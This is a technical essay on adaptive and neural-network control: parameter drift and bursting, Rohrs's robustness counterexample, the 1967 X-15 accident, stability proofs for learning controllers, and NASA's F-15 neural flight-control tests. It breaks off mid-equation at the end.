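|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 9 |
| 0.1 | −50 | 49 |
| −0.5 | +10 | −11 |

As the estimates drift from 1 towards 0, the output keeps following the command and the loop becomes faster. Once they reach −0.5, a deviation grows about 22,000-fold in a second. A real plant would probably become unstable sooner, because a feedback gain of 49 leaves little tolerance for delay. The violent motion supplies the missing information, the estimates return to sensible values, and the output settles again. Engineers call this bursting. The next drift can begin at once, so a long record of quiet operation is poor evidence that the controller is safe.

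The missing ingredient is persistent excitation, the condition that signals vary enough for the unknown parameters to be identified from them. Collect the signals that multiply the unknown parameters into a vector φ, here (−y, u). The vector is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ α I over the window from t to t + T,

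where I is the identity matrix. In words, every combination of the parameters must leave a visible trace in the data within each window. With y and u both constant at R, the matrix is R²T times [1, −1; −1, 1]. It gives zero for equal changes in the two parameters, which is the direction of the drift. If u is sin t instead, the condition holds over one cycle with α of about 0.6, and the data determine both b and c.

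A single sine wave can provide enough information to identify two parameters of a linear plant, and more parameters need more frequencies. Neural networks usually need much more varied input. In Narendra and Parthasarathy's simulation, a network followed a slow sine wave but failed once they froze its weights, because its input had varied too little. Constantly moving the plant about would supply this variety, but operators want a furnace held at one temperature and passengers want a smooth flight. This is Feldbaum's conflict between probing and caution again, because better control leaves the controller with less to learn from.

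### Rohrs's counterexample

The proofs of the 1970s assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between its input and its output. Real plants have fast dynamics that no design model includes, so nobody knows this number exactly. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined what happens when the assumption is false.

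The design model was 2/(s + 1), meaning y′ = −y + 2u. The simulated plant multiplied this by 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a heavily damped lag that dies out about fifteen times as fast as the main response and has almost no effect on slow signals. The controller was u = k_r r + k_y y, and its two gains were meant to make the plant behave like the reference model 3/(s + 3). On the design model the right gains are k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1. The simulations started from 1.14 and −0.65. If the gains had been frozen there, the loop would have been stable. The feedback gain could have risen 26-fold, to about 17 in magnitude, before the loop became unstable, a margin few conventional controllers have.

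With learning switched on, the results were these:

| Command r | Disturbance added to the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output settles into a steady oscillation, k_y drifts, then instability |
| 0 | 3 | output settles for a long time, k_y drifts, then instability |

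In the last case, the command is zero, so the reference model's output is zero and the error equals the measured output. The learning rule for k_y multiplies the two, which gives dk_y/dt = −(measured output)². Because a square is never negative, k_y can only fall, which strengthens the feedback. Stronger feedback reduces the measured output but never brings it to zero, so the drift continues until the gain reaches the limit of 17. A slow-drift calculation gives a time of roughly 800 seconds for a disturbance of 3. A disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long but still makes the loop unstable if it persists.

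Sine waves cause drift for a related reason. When the error and a measured signal oscillate at the same frequency, their product generally has a nonzero average, which the learning rule keeps adding up indefinitely. Rohrs and colleagues proved that this part of the algorithm has infinite gain. They also simulated a plant whose hidden dynamics were slower and less damped. A disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t destabilised it in about the same time, because the feedback gain had to drift much less to make it unstable.

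Another, faster mechanism causes instability at 16.1 radians per second. The true plant lags by 180 degrees at that frequency, so its output moves in the opposite direction to the input. When the output is too low, the rule raises k_r to push it up, but the higher gain pushes it further down. The larger error then makes the rule raise k_r even faster.

Rohrs and colleagues found the same weakness in many published algorithms, including the self-tuning regulator. Filtering the error only moved the dangerous frequency lower. They concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives" to other methods.

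Anderson thinks that verdict is too broad. He describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and treats it as a failure that can be explained and remedied. The first simulation supports his view. About 95% of the command's power was at 16.1 radians per second, where the design model predicts a lag of 86 degrees but the plant's actual lag is 180 degrees. The reference model lags by 79 degrees at that frequency, and no pair of fixed gains could have given the plant that lag. The rule was therefore adjusting the gains in response to an error they could not remove. A designer can avoid this by keeping commands within the frequencies where the design model is accurate.

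Disturbances are harder to dismiss because, as Rohrs and colleagues pointed out, the designer doesn't choose them. But in their disturbance simulations the command was constant, and a constant command of 2 fixes only the sum of the two gains, at 0.5. The gains could drift while keeping that sum, much as the estimates did before a burst. Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the later remedies into two groups. Some researchers kept the learning rule and required persistently exciting commands, and others changed the rule, for instance with dead zones or weight damping, which the next section covers. The counterexample therefore counts against the algorithms as published in 1983 and any neural controller that learns online by the same kind of rule without such protection, but it doesn't rule out adaptive control in general.

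### A model is good only for some controllers

Anderson also points out that an identified model is valid only for a limited range of controllers, and that an adaptive algorithm may choose a controller outside that range even when the learning rule has converged.

Rohrs's plant illustrates this. Under the feedback u = −K y, the design model 2/(s + 1) has its pole at −(1 + 2K), so the modeled loop is stable for every positive K and always responds faster as K increases. At K = 1 the real loop is also stable and settles quickly. At K = 20 the model's pole is at −41, which implies a very fast response, but the real loop is unstable.

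Suppose an adaptive controller collects data while running at K = 1, fits the model almost perfectly, and then redesigns itself for maximum speed. It may jump to K = 20 in one step. The hidden dynamics that can make the loop unstable at K = 20 barely affect the output at K = 1, so more data collected at K = 1 would not help much. It is safer to raise the gain a little, identify the plant again under the new controller, and continue only if the model still fits.

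Anderson also discusses multiple-model adaptive control, in which the engineer prepares a set of models with a controller for each, and the system switches to the controller whose model best fits recent data. Each controller can then be a fixed one that somebody has checked. The engineer still has to space the models closely enough that each possible plant is stable under the controller the system is likely to switch to. A plant with several unknown parameters may need a great many models.

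### The X-15 accident of 15 November 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. Three X-15s made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, reaching speeds up to Mach 6.7 and altitudes up to 354,200 feet. The tail surfaces steered the aircraft in thick air but had almost no effect at the top of a high-altitude flight, where small rockets called reaction controls steered it instead.

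On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the control gains. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell. The MH-96 adjusted one gain in each of the pitch, roll and yaw axes by a fixed electronic rule, without a neural network.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the controller adjusted its gain. The controller compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the rate that a simple reference model produced from the pilot's stick movement, and multiplied the difference by the gain. It raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of oscillating, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. This let the aircraft respond in nearly the same way at very different speeds and altitudes, and the designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data.

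The drawback of this method was its small gain margin, which Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, put at nearly zero by design. Conventional designers ask for at least a factor of two. The method also treated oscillation at one frequency as the sign of excessive gain. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all contain some of that frequency, so each could lower the gain needlessly. A large slow signal could instead saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, letting the gain rise past the stable limit.

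Even so, the system flew 65 times with only two persistent failures, each confined to one axis. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in dense air and better in thin air, where it damped oscillations earlier in the re-entry. They were less comfortable with how much control it had. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reconstructs one of the odd episodes, Neil Armstrong's flight of April 1962. Armstrong pushed the nose down while an automatic mode that held the angle of attack opposed him, and the aircraft skipped off the atmosphere. The roll controller had begun oscillating 30 seconds before the skip.

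On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for its 65th flight, with a planned peak altitude of 250,000 feet. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc one minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, and the electrical noise lasted almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments, and switched his main attitude display to a rarely used precision mode. During a planned rocking of the wings, the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right.

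The noise also reached the MH-96 and repeatedly drove its gains down. This would have mattered little in dense air, but the system switched the reaction-control rockets on when the average gain reached 90% of its maximum and off when it fell to 60%. Thompson and Welsh describe how the rockets were therefore off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and Adams had no indicator showing this. The rockets happened to come back on just before several of his planned manoeuvres, which made the fault harder to notice.

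Shortly after the peak, Adams began using a separate left-hand stick that fired the rockets directly. He apparently misread the display and turned the aircraft further from its heading. At about 240,000 feet it was pointing at right angles to its path, and it went into a spin at roughly Mach 5. Thirty-six seconds before he reported the spin, ground control had told him he was in good shape.

The aircraft came out of the spin near 120,000 feet in an inverted dive. By then, large stick commands and fast rotation had hidden the signals that normally lowered the gains, and all three gains had risen to their maximum. As the air thickened, the pitch loop went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. They controlled both roll and pitch, so Adams lost control of both. Seventeen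 seconds after the limit cycle began, the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

Investigators have disagreed about how much the adaptive controller was to blame. Thompson and Welsh wrote that the adaptive concept was not solely responsible, since faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation. But they still held it partly responsible, because it was meant to cope with such practical limits. The system had worked as its designers intended, but they had not foreseen this combination of events.

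Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put more weight on the control theory. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, modelling the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the departure from the planned path and a limit cycle, but not the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. They blame gains that were inadequate after the aircraft's behaviour changed, and more generally the lack of a stability proof. A modern adaptive controller with such a proof completed the same simulated flight. Their 2010 paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, re-examines the flight with a controller based on Lyapunov's method.

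The simulation is good evidence for the newer controller but weaker evidence of what caused the crash. It modeled a weakened tail surface. Thompson and Welsh, who drew on data from the flight, give a different account, in which the noise lowered the gains and switched off the rockets. The newer controller also had advantages besides its proof. It used more measurements, allowed for the limits of the actuators, and started from conventional gains designed at ten points along the path it was to fly.

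In NASA's later analysis, Barshi and colleagues spread the blame more widely. In their view, the underlying cause was management's failure to require environmental tests of the experiment before it flew, and the immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to the faults. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Adams also had a very heavy workload, a display whose meaning changed with its mode, and no reliable backup instrument at high altitude. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise point to design oversights in how the aircraft presented information to its pilot.

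In the same analysis, the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was still a contributing factor, and the loads from that oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues add that Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he took up the left-hand stick, and that doing so would probably have prevented the limit cycle. Although the adaptive controller did not start the accident, it turned electrical noise into a loss of control above the atmosphere, and after the spin its gains were at their highest when they needed to be lower.

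NASA kept using adaptive control after the X-15. It flew adaptive neural controllers on an F-15, and the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

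## Why a good approximation is not yet a stable controller, and what the stability proofs add

Around 1989 Cybenko, Hornik and others proved that neural networks are universal approximators of continuous functions. It is tempting to conclude that a network can therefore control any plant. Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Mathematical Theory of Neural Networks*, call this use of the approximation results "very misleading". Spelled out, the argument runs:

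1. A controller is a function that turns the plant's state into an input.
2. Some continuous function of this kind controls the plant well.
3. A large enough network matches that function to within any tolerance.
4. Training will find the weights of such a network.
5. A controller that nearly matches a good controller is also good.

The definition of a controller is harmless if the sensors measure the whole state. The other four statements can all fail.

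### Accuracy on a bounded region

Given a continuous function on a closed, bounded set S and any tolerance above zero, the approximation theorem guarantees that some network matches the function to within that tolerance at every point in S. One hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) is enough, and the units' response curve can be almost anything except a polynomial. Outside S, the error can be any size.

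Consider the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), which doubles a deviation at every step. An engineer who doesn't know the term 2x trains a network f_est to imitate it, and uses the controller

u = −f_est(x) + 0.5x.

With a perfect estimate, the deviation would halve at every step. Suppose that f_est is within e of 2x for |x| up to 1 and flat beyond, as a network of S-shaped units becomes once they have all levelled off. Inside the fitted range, the next deviation is at most 0.5|x| + e, so x settles within 2e of zero. Beyond x = 1 the network's output stays near 2, and the loop becomes x(k+1) = 2.5x(k) − 2. This has an unstable equilibrium at x = 4/3, which separates recovery from failure:

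| Start | Next four values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.25, 1.13, 0.81, 0.41 | recovers |
| 1.4 | 1.5, 1.75, 2.38, 3.94 | diverges |

The figures are for a negligible e, but any e below 0.05 gives the same two outcomes. A more accurate fit on the same range leaves the boundary at about 4/3. Fitting the network for |x| up to 10 would move it to about 13.3, so the engineer can enlarge the safe region but not make it infinite. Bell-shaped (Gaussian) units do worse, because their output falls to zero far from the data and the loop becomes x(k+1) = 2.5x(k). Larger networks also have a limited safe region. Van Nuland (2024) proved that at a large enough scale a network's output must take on simple wedge-shaped patterns, even if it fits its data well at a smaller scale.

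An estimate can also be close in value but have the wrong slope. The estimate f_est(x) = 2x + 0.01 sin(200x) is never wrong by more than 0.01. Near zero, however, it turns the loop into x(k+1) ≈ −1.5x(k), so the operating point is unstable, and a tiny deviation flips sign and grows by half at every step. Once the state is within 0.02 of zero, it stays within that range, which is good enough for most machines. A good approximation can give this kind of guarantee, called ultimate boundedness, in which the error enters a fixed range and stays there but may not reach zero.

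### Finding the network

The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but it gives neither a method for finding them nor a practical network size. Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek (1999), in *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, call the number of hidden units needed for a general two-layer network an open problem. Faulwasser, Hempel and Streif (2024) note that shallow networks may still have trouble learning and generalising, and may need more weights than deeper ones.

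One answer is to train for stability directly. Yu and Annaswamy, in *Neural Control for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, assumed the plant's equations were fully known. They chose a Lyapunov function V from the plant's linear approximation and set a rate at which V should fall. Training penalised the network at every sample point where V fell more slowly than that. They tested the method on a simulated plant with two states, using 120 Gaussian units and 441 training points. With the trained network, V fell everywhere except very close to the operating point, whereas with a linear controller it rose in some regions further out.

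Yu and Annaswamy also proved a theorem that shows what approximation contributes. If some continuous control law makes V fall at the required rate throughout a bounded set, then there is a network that brings the state as close to the operating point as desired from any start within some smaller set. The theorem assumes that the continuous law exists and doesn't prove it. Training at sample points also leaves the points between them unchecked, a problem that later work on machine-checked certificates tries to fix.

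### When no continuous law will do

Some plants have no controller that works everywhere. For example, once the earlier plant with a limited actuator deviated by more than 5, no input could bring it back.

For other plants, every good controller is discontinuous. Suppose a motor must bring a turntable to a mark at 0 degrees from any starting angle. It must turn the turntable backwards from just past the mark and forwards from just short of it. A continuous speed command must therefore also be zero at some other angle, and a turntable that starts there never moves. The natural solution is to turn the shorter way round and pick a direction at 180 degrees, which makes the command discontinuous.

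Networks with smooth units cannot copy a jump exactly. In *Feedback stabilization using two-hidden-layer nets*, Sontag (1992) showed that whether networks with threshold units, which switch between 0 and 1, can do so depends on the number of layers. His result does not concern accuracy or the number of units.

A function that is 1 inside a square and 0 outside shows the difference between one hidden layer and two. A threshold unit switches along a complete straight line, and its output jumps by the same amount everywhere on that line. The target function jumps by 1 along each side of the square but does not jump where the line continues past the corner. A weighted sum of threshold units cannot match both, so its error is at least a quarter somewhere, however many units it has. A network with a second hidden layer can represent the function exactly. Four units in the first layer each test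 one side of the square, and their outputs add up to 4 inside it and at most 3 outside. A unit in the second layer with its threshold at 3.5 then outputs 1 inside the square and 0 outside.

A local error of this kind can matter a great deal in control. Sontag and Sussmann describe how a network may copy a discontinuous law well except on a thin ring around the operating point. If the plant moves outwards everywhere on the ring, no state outside it can reach the operating point. Sontag constructed discrete-time plants that other controllers can stabilise, but on which every controller with one hidden layer leaves some motion cycling forever. He also proved that a network with two hidden layers and threshold units can stabilise any plant that can be stabilised. The difference arises because control is an inverse problem. The controller has to find an input that leads to a desired result, and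 when several inputs do, it may have to jump from one to another.

Sontag (1991), in an earlier conference paper of the same title, said he wanted to find the limits of network architectures, not to offer a practical method. These limits matter less for many common machines. Sontag and Sussmann suggest that experiments with one hidden layer had succeeded because almost all of them used feedback-linearisable plants, in which a suitable input can cancel the nonlinear terms. Such plants have continuous stabilising laws. One hidden layer also suits some linear plants with limited actuators, which linear feedback can't in general stabilise globally.

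A continuous control law can produce exactly the desired output and still be the wrong one for a network to copy. The exact inverse of Narendra and Parthasarathy's non-minimum-phase plant is an example, because the control input it generates can grow without bound. The engineer has to choose a different law, usually one that allows some output error to keep the input bounded.

### The Lyapunov proof for a network that learns online

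The stability proofs of the 1990s took another approach. They let the network learn while it controls the plant, and derived the learning rule from a Lyapunov function, as adaptive control had done since the 1960s. The simplest version has one state:

dx/dt = W\*φ(x) + ε + u.

Here φ(x) is a list of fixed functions, such as Gaussian bumps at different positions, and W\* is the list of ideal weights, which nobody knows. The term ε contains everything the network cannot represent, along with any disturbance, and its size never exceeds a bound E. The goal is to keep x near zero. The controller uses its current weights W to cancel the unknown function, and adds ordinary feedback with gain k:

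u = −Wφ(x) − kx.

Writing D = W\* − W for the weight error, the closed loop is

dx/dt = −kx + Dφ(x) + ε.

Now take V = x²/2 + D²/(2γ), where γ is the learning speed and D² means the sum of the squared weight errors. Since W\* is constant, D changes at the rate −dW/dt, and so

dV/dt = −kx² + xε + D[xφ(x) − (1/γ) dW/dt].

The unknown D appears only in the last term. The learning rule dW/dt = γxφ(x) makes the bracket zero, which leaves

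dV/dt = −kx² + xε ≤ −|x| (k|x| − E).

If E is zero, V never rises and x tends to zero. Lewis and colleagues point out that the rule is backpropagation for a single layer, with the measured tracking error in place of a teacher's correction.

This proof no longer requires training to find the ideal weights W\*. Those weights must exist, but W may settle far from them while x goes to zero. The weights can start at zero, in which case the feedback term −kx has to keep the plant under control until the network has learned enough to help.

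When E is not zero, the inequality guarantees a decrease in V only while |x| is greater than E/k. Otherwise V may rise, and because x is then small, a lasting rise has to come from the weights.

For example, take φ(x) = x, W\* = 1, k = 1, γ = 10 and a constant disturbance of 0.1, and start with the correct weight, W = 1. The loop is dx/dt = −Wx + 0.1, so x stays close to 0.1/W, inside the band of 0.1. The weight grows at the rate 10x², or about 0.1/W², so after t seconds W is roughly the cube root of 1 + 0.3t. After 1000 seconds, W is 6.7 and x has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.015. An operator would see only steadily improving control. But if the real plant has a delay of 0.1 seconds that the design left out, the loop becomes unstable once the total feedback gain W + k reaches about 15, which takes roughly two and a half hours. Rohrs's simulated controllers failed in a similar way.

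### Four ways to stop the drift

Lewis and colleagues prove that the weights stay bounded under the unmodified rule if the signals in φ are persistently exciting. Designers can guarantee such signals in few plants, so they usually change the rule instead. Researchers in adaptive control had developed the main remedies by the late 1980s. The table shows each remedy applied to the example above, where the weight grows without limit under the unmodified rule.

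| Remedy | Learning rule | What the designer chooses | Where W settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | dW/dt = γxφ, but zero while x is within d of zero | d, at least E/k | 1, with d = 0.1 |
| σ-modification | dW/dt = γ(xφ − σW) | leak rate σ | 2.2, with σ = 0.001 |
| e-modification | dW/dt = γ(xφ − κ·abs(x)·W) | leak factor κ | 3.2, with κ = 0.01 |
| Projection | dW/dt = γxφ, but W may not leave a chosen range | a range that contains W\* | 2, with an upper limit of 2 |

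A dead zone stops learning where the proof no longer holds, but the designer has to know how large the disturbance and the approximation error can be. If d is 0.005 in the example, which is 20 times too small, W climbs to 20, by which point the delayed loop is unstable. If d is too large, the controller ignores errors it could have corrected. A dead zone also caused problems in flight on NASA's F-15.

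The σ-modification makes the weights leak steadily towards zero. It requires no bound on the disturbance, but the leak continues even when there is no error to correct. Without the disturbance, x decays to zero, adaptation stops restoring the weight, and W falls from its correct value of 1 towards 0. The e-modification reduces this loss by making the leak proportional to the error. With κ = 0.1 and the disturbance removed when x is 0.1, W ends at about 0.95.

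The leak also changes the proof. Suppose the designer knows that the ideal weights are no larger than B. With the e-modification,

dV/dt ≤ −|x| [k|x| + κ|D|(|D| − B) − E].

For large weight errors the new term κ|D|² dominates the bracket, so V can no longer rise through unlimited drift. Completing the square shows that V cannot rise if either

|x| > (E + κB²/4)/k or |D| > B/2 + √(B²/4 + E/κ).

With B = 1 and the other numbers as before, reducing κ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the limit on x from 0.125 to 0.10 but raises the limit on D from 1.6 to 3.7. A weaker leak therefore gives a slightly better bound on tracking and a much worse one on the weights.

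Projection changes the learning rule only when a weight reaches the edge of its permitted range. Stopping the weight there can't increase V, because the ideal weight lies inside the range. Projection works well if the designer knows a narrow range, which is easier to find for a physical quantity such as a mass than for a weight inside a network.

*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) shows that machine learning uses similar rules. The σ-modification is the same as penalising the squared size of the weights, a standard protection against overfitting. A dead zone resembles stopping the training early, and projection corresponds directly to projected gradient descent. Machine learning uses these methods to limit overfitting, which makes a network inaccurate on new data, whereas adaptive control uses them to limit weight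 drift, which can destabilise the plant.

### What the 1990s proofs established

Sanner and Slotine (1992), in *Gaussian networks for direct adaptive control*, proved global stability for a controller built around a Gaussian network. The proof covers plants whose input acts directly on the highest derivative of the output. The exact inverse of such a plant has no hidden dynamics that could be unstable. The proof also assumes that the unknown function is smooth enough.

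*Stable adaptive neural network controller*, a patent by Sanner and Slotine, explains how to choose the network. The Gaussian units sit on a regular grid in the state space, and only their output weights change during learning. The more rapidly the unknown function can vary, the finer the grid must be, much as a sound recording with higher pitches needs a higher sampling rate. The designer can use assumed limits on this variation to calculate a bound on the approximation error, then use that bound to set the width of the dead zone.

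The grid covers only a bounded region, so another controller must take over outside it. Sanner and Slotine used sliding control, which pushes the state back hard enough to overcome the worst case the designer thinks possible. In the doubling example, an engineer might know only that the unknown slope lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Outside the fitted range, the controller could then use u = −2x, which at least halves the deviation at every step, so a trajectory starting at 1.4 would no longer diverge. Sanner and Slotine blended the two controllers smoothly across a transition zone because abrupt switching could make the input chatter.

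In one of Sanner and Slotine's simulations, the complete controller cut the worst tracking error during the first five seconds to a tenth of that with the conventional parts alone. The error reached the dead zone within 50 seconds. They also warned that the network can compensate only for states it measures. The designer must keep fast components out of the control signal, because they could excite vibrations that the model omits.

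Marios Polycarpou and Petros Ioannou used projection to keep the weights bounded in 1991. In 1992 they proved convergence under the assumption that a network could represent the plant exactly, with no approximation error. Polycarpou published a scheme in 1996 that estimates a bound on the network's error during operation, so the designer doesn't have to know the bound in advance, and he proved ultimate boundedness.

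In a 1996 paper, Lewis, Yeşildirek and Liu let both layers of a network learn. Stability is then harder to prove, because the inner weights act through a curve and the cancellation of D no longer works. They replaced the curve with its tangent at the current weights and treated the remainder as an extra disturbance. The remainder grows with the weight error and the tracking error, so the controller needs both the e-modification and a feedback term that grows with the weights. Lewis's book sets out the approach in full.

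Lewis and colleagues proved that, for rigid robot arms with a motor torque at every joint, the tracking error and the network weights are ultimately bounded. The proof assumes a bounded desired path, bounded disturbances, a known bound on the ideal weights, and a feedback gain above a stated minimum. The arm must also start close enough to the path to remain where the approximation is good. For plain backpropagation, they could prove stability only with no disturbances, no approximation error and no error from linearizing the network. They comment that the last condition "amounts to the assumption that f(x) is linear!"

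In another simulation, of a two-joint arm with one-metre links, ordinary feedback alone kept the errors bounded but tracked poorly. A network with one learning layer tracked fairly well under the unmodified rule, but its weights became large. With the e-modification, the tracking was much better and the weights were smaller. A conventional adaptive controller did well when it had the exact form of the arm's equations, but very badly when any part was missing. The strongest argument for using a network is that the same set of functions can serve for any rigid arm, whereas the conventional designer has to derive new equations for each one.

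### Objections to the proofs, and replies

Critics can fairly ask how an engineer can know a bound on the ideal weights of a network when the function it approximates is unknown. Lewis and colleagues reply that most of the constants in their conditions need not be calculated, since simulation shows whether the network is large enough. That is sensible engineering, but it replaces part of the proof with testing. The bound on the ideal weights also appears in the control law, so the designer has to choose a value for it.

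Wen Yu, in *Robust Black-Box Identification with Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, argued that dead zones and σ-modification are unnecessary for learning a plant model. He wrote that they require information about the modelling error and can make the model less accurate. His rule divides each learning step by a measure of the signals' size. In his simulation, learning was stable with a step factor of 1 and unstable with 2. However, he assumed that the plant's output is bounded, which a controller's designer has to prove. His inequality limits the average squared prediction error but still allows the weights to drift while that error is small. This drift may do no harm when modelling a stable plant, but in a control loop it changes the feedback.

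According to Verma's *A Survey on Machine Learning Applied to Dynamic Physical Systems* (2020), Chen and Narendra combined a robust linear adaptive controller with several neural ones in 2002 and switched to whichever had been predicting the plant's behavior best. They proved that, for a class of nonlinear plants, all signals stay bounded however the networks learn, so the networks can improve performance without risking instability.

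Ultimate boundedness is also weak protection during the transient, before the errors settle. V combines the tracking error with the weight error, so V can fall while x grows. With κ = 0.1 in the one-state example, the calculated limit for x was 0.125, but starting from x = 0 with the correct weight, V alone guarantees only that |x| stays below about 0.5. Lewis and colleagues call their limits "practical" bounds and expect any excursions beyond them to be very small. This may well be true of most plants, but if the network is accurate only for |x| below 0.4, the proof does not guarantee that x stays within that range. Learning ten times faster would lower the guaranteed limit from about 0.5 to about 0.16, but fast learning can itself destabilise a plant with lag, as the MIT rule showed.

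The same difficulty affects the claim that raising the feedback gain can make the tracking error as small as desired. The claim is correct for the plant in the proof, but with the 0.1-second delay, the gain in the one-state example can't go much above 15, so the disturbance will always leave some error.

The proofs also assume that the actuator delivers whatever input the controller commands. A saturated motor cannot supply the full −kx, so the −kx² term that makes V fall is reduced. Meanwhile, the learning rule keeps adjusting the weights in response to an error that these adjustments can't reduce. Lewis and colleagues extended their designs to arms with flexible links and to the electrical dynamics of the motors, which covers some of the behaviour missing from the earlier proofs. Each extension needs a new derivation, and the proof still doesn't cover behaviour that the designer hasn't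 thought of.

Network size is a more serious obstacle for plants with many states. Lewis and colleagues cite a result by Barron that with n inputs and L fixed functions, the worst-case error can't shrink faster than 1/L^(2/n). Cutting the error to a tenth then takes at least 10 times as many functions with two inputs, 1000 times with six, and 100,000 times with ten, which is the number of inputs to the network for their two-joint arm. Letting the inner layer learn avoids this limit, and in their simulation ten hidden units were enough. Engineers can also use what they know about the machine. Lewis and colleagues split the arm's equations into inertia, velocity, gravity and friction terms, and use a small network for each term unless its formula is known.

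Recent work often analyses the network in the loop directly instead of comparing it with an ideal function. *Stabilization of linear finite-dimensional systems using continuous neural networks* (Loko, Meurer and Prieur, 2026) does this for linear plants, with an idealised network of infinitely many units in each layer. It uses a sector constraint, which confines a nonlinear curve between two straight lines, to obtain linear stability conditions for the nonlinear closed loop.

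The doubling plant shows how a sector works. Any controller for it can be written as u = −s(x)x, which gives x(k+1) = [2 − s(x)]x(k). If s(x) stays between two fixed values inside the range from 1 to 3, the deviation shrinks at every step, whatever the controller's shape. With the flat network, s(x) = 2/x − 0.5 beyond x = 1, which falls to 1 at x = 4/3, the same boundary as before. An engineer can check this without knowing any ideal weights or how the network was trained, but the check applies only to a controller with frozen weights.

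## Flight tests of adaptive neural controllers

The proofs of the 1990s bounded tracking errors and network weights, but they did not show whether a pilot could comfortably fly an aircraft whose controller was learning. NASA began to test this in early 2006 on an F-15 fighter. Engineers programmed the flight computer to disable part of the controls in mid-air, and two test pilots flew the aircraft with the network off and then with it on.

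The design followed work by Anthony Calise and colleagues, who combined an approximate inverse model of the aircraft with a network that learns to correct the inverse's errors. Calise's approach had already flown on the X-36, a small, tailless, remotely piloted fighter. According to NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory contracted Boeing to demonstrate that a neural network could compensate for damaged or malfunctioning flaps, ailerons and rudders. Boeing made two demonstration flights in December 1998. NASA concluded that the approach had been proven viable, although two flights can show little about reliability. Boeing also tried adaptive autopilots on guided bombs, and that work came closest to everyday use.

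### How the F-15 controller worked

The test aircraft had extra control surfaces called canards ahead of the wing, and no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and any control surface. Its main pitch controls were the stabilators, two horizontal tail surfaces that moved together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to help it roll.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the controller. It first passes the pilot's stick movement through a reference model, which computes how a pleasant aircraft would respond. In roll the model is

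τ dp_ref/dt = K δ − p_ref,

where δ is the sideways stick position, p_ref the desired roll rate, K the roll rate per inch of stick and τ the time the roll takes to build up. The pitch model is similar but second-order, like a well-damped weight on a spring.

Dynamic inversion then computes the surface movements that would produce the desired acceleration. If a simple onboard model of the aircraft is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the surfaces should move by u = B⁻¹(c − Ax) to produce an acceleration c. The model is approximate, so a PID controller adds a correction based on the difference between the desired and measured rotation rates. The network adds a further correction for errors too large for the PID controller to handle well.

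NASA used a sigma-pi network, which adds up weighted products of its inputs. With three inputs, a full network has eight terms: a constant, the three inputs, their three pairwise products and the product of all three. For the F-15, NASA left out the products to keep the number of weights small and the analysis simple. Each of the three networks therefore computed a weighted sum of 6 signals in roll, 7 in pitch and 10 in yaw. A presentation accompanying Burken, Hanson and colleagues' *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* gave universal approximation as a reason for using neural networks, but a weighted sum of a few fixed signals does not have that property. With its 23 adjustable gains, the F-15 controller was closer to the older adaptive controllers.

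As a simplified example, suppose the controller commands a pitch acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared, but one stabilator is stuck and the aircraft delivers only 5. If the network adds a correction equal to the command, the working stabilator moves twice as far and the acceleration returns to 10. This requires a weight of 1 on the command signal. NASA limited the weight's magnitude to 0.5, which would raise the acceleration only to 7.5 and leave the PID controller to supply the rest. In flight, the weight often reached its limit.

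The learning rule was the e-modification from the previous section:

dW/dt = −G(e b + L|e|W),

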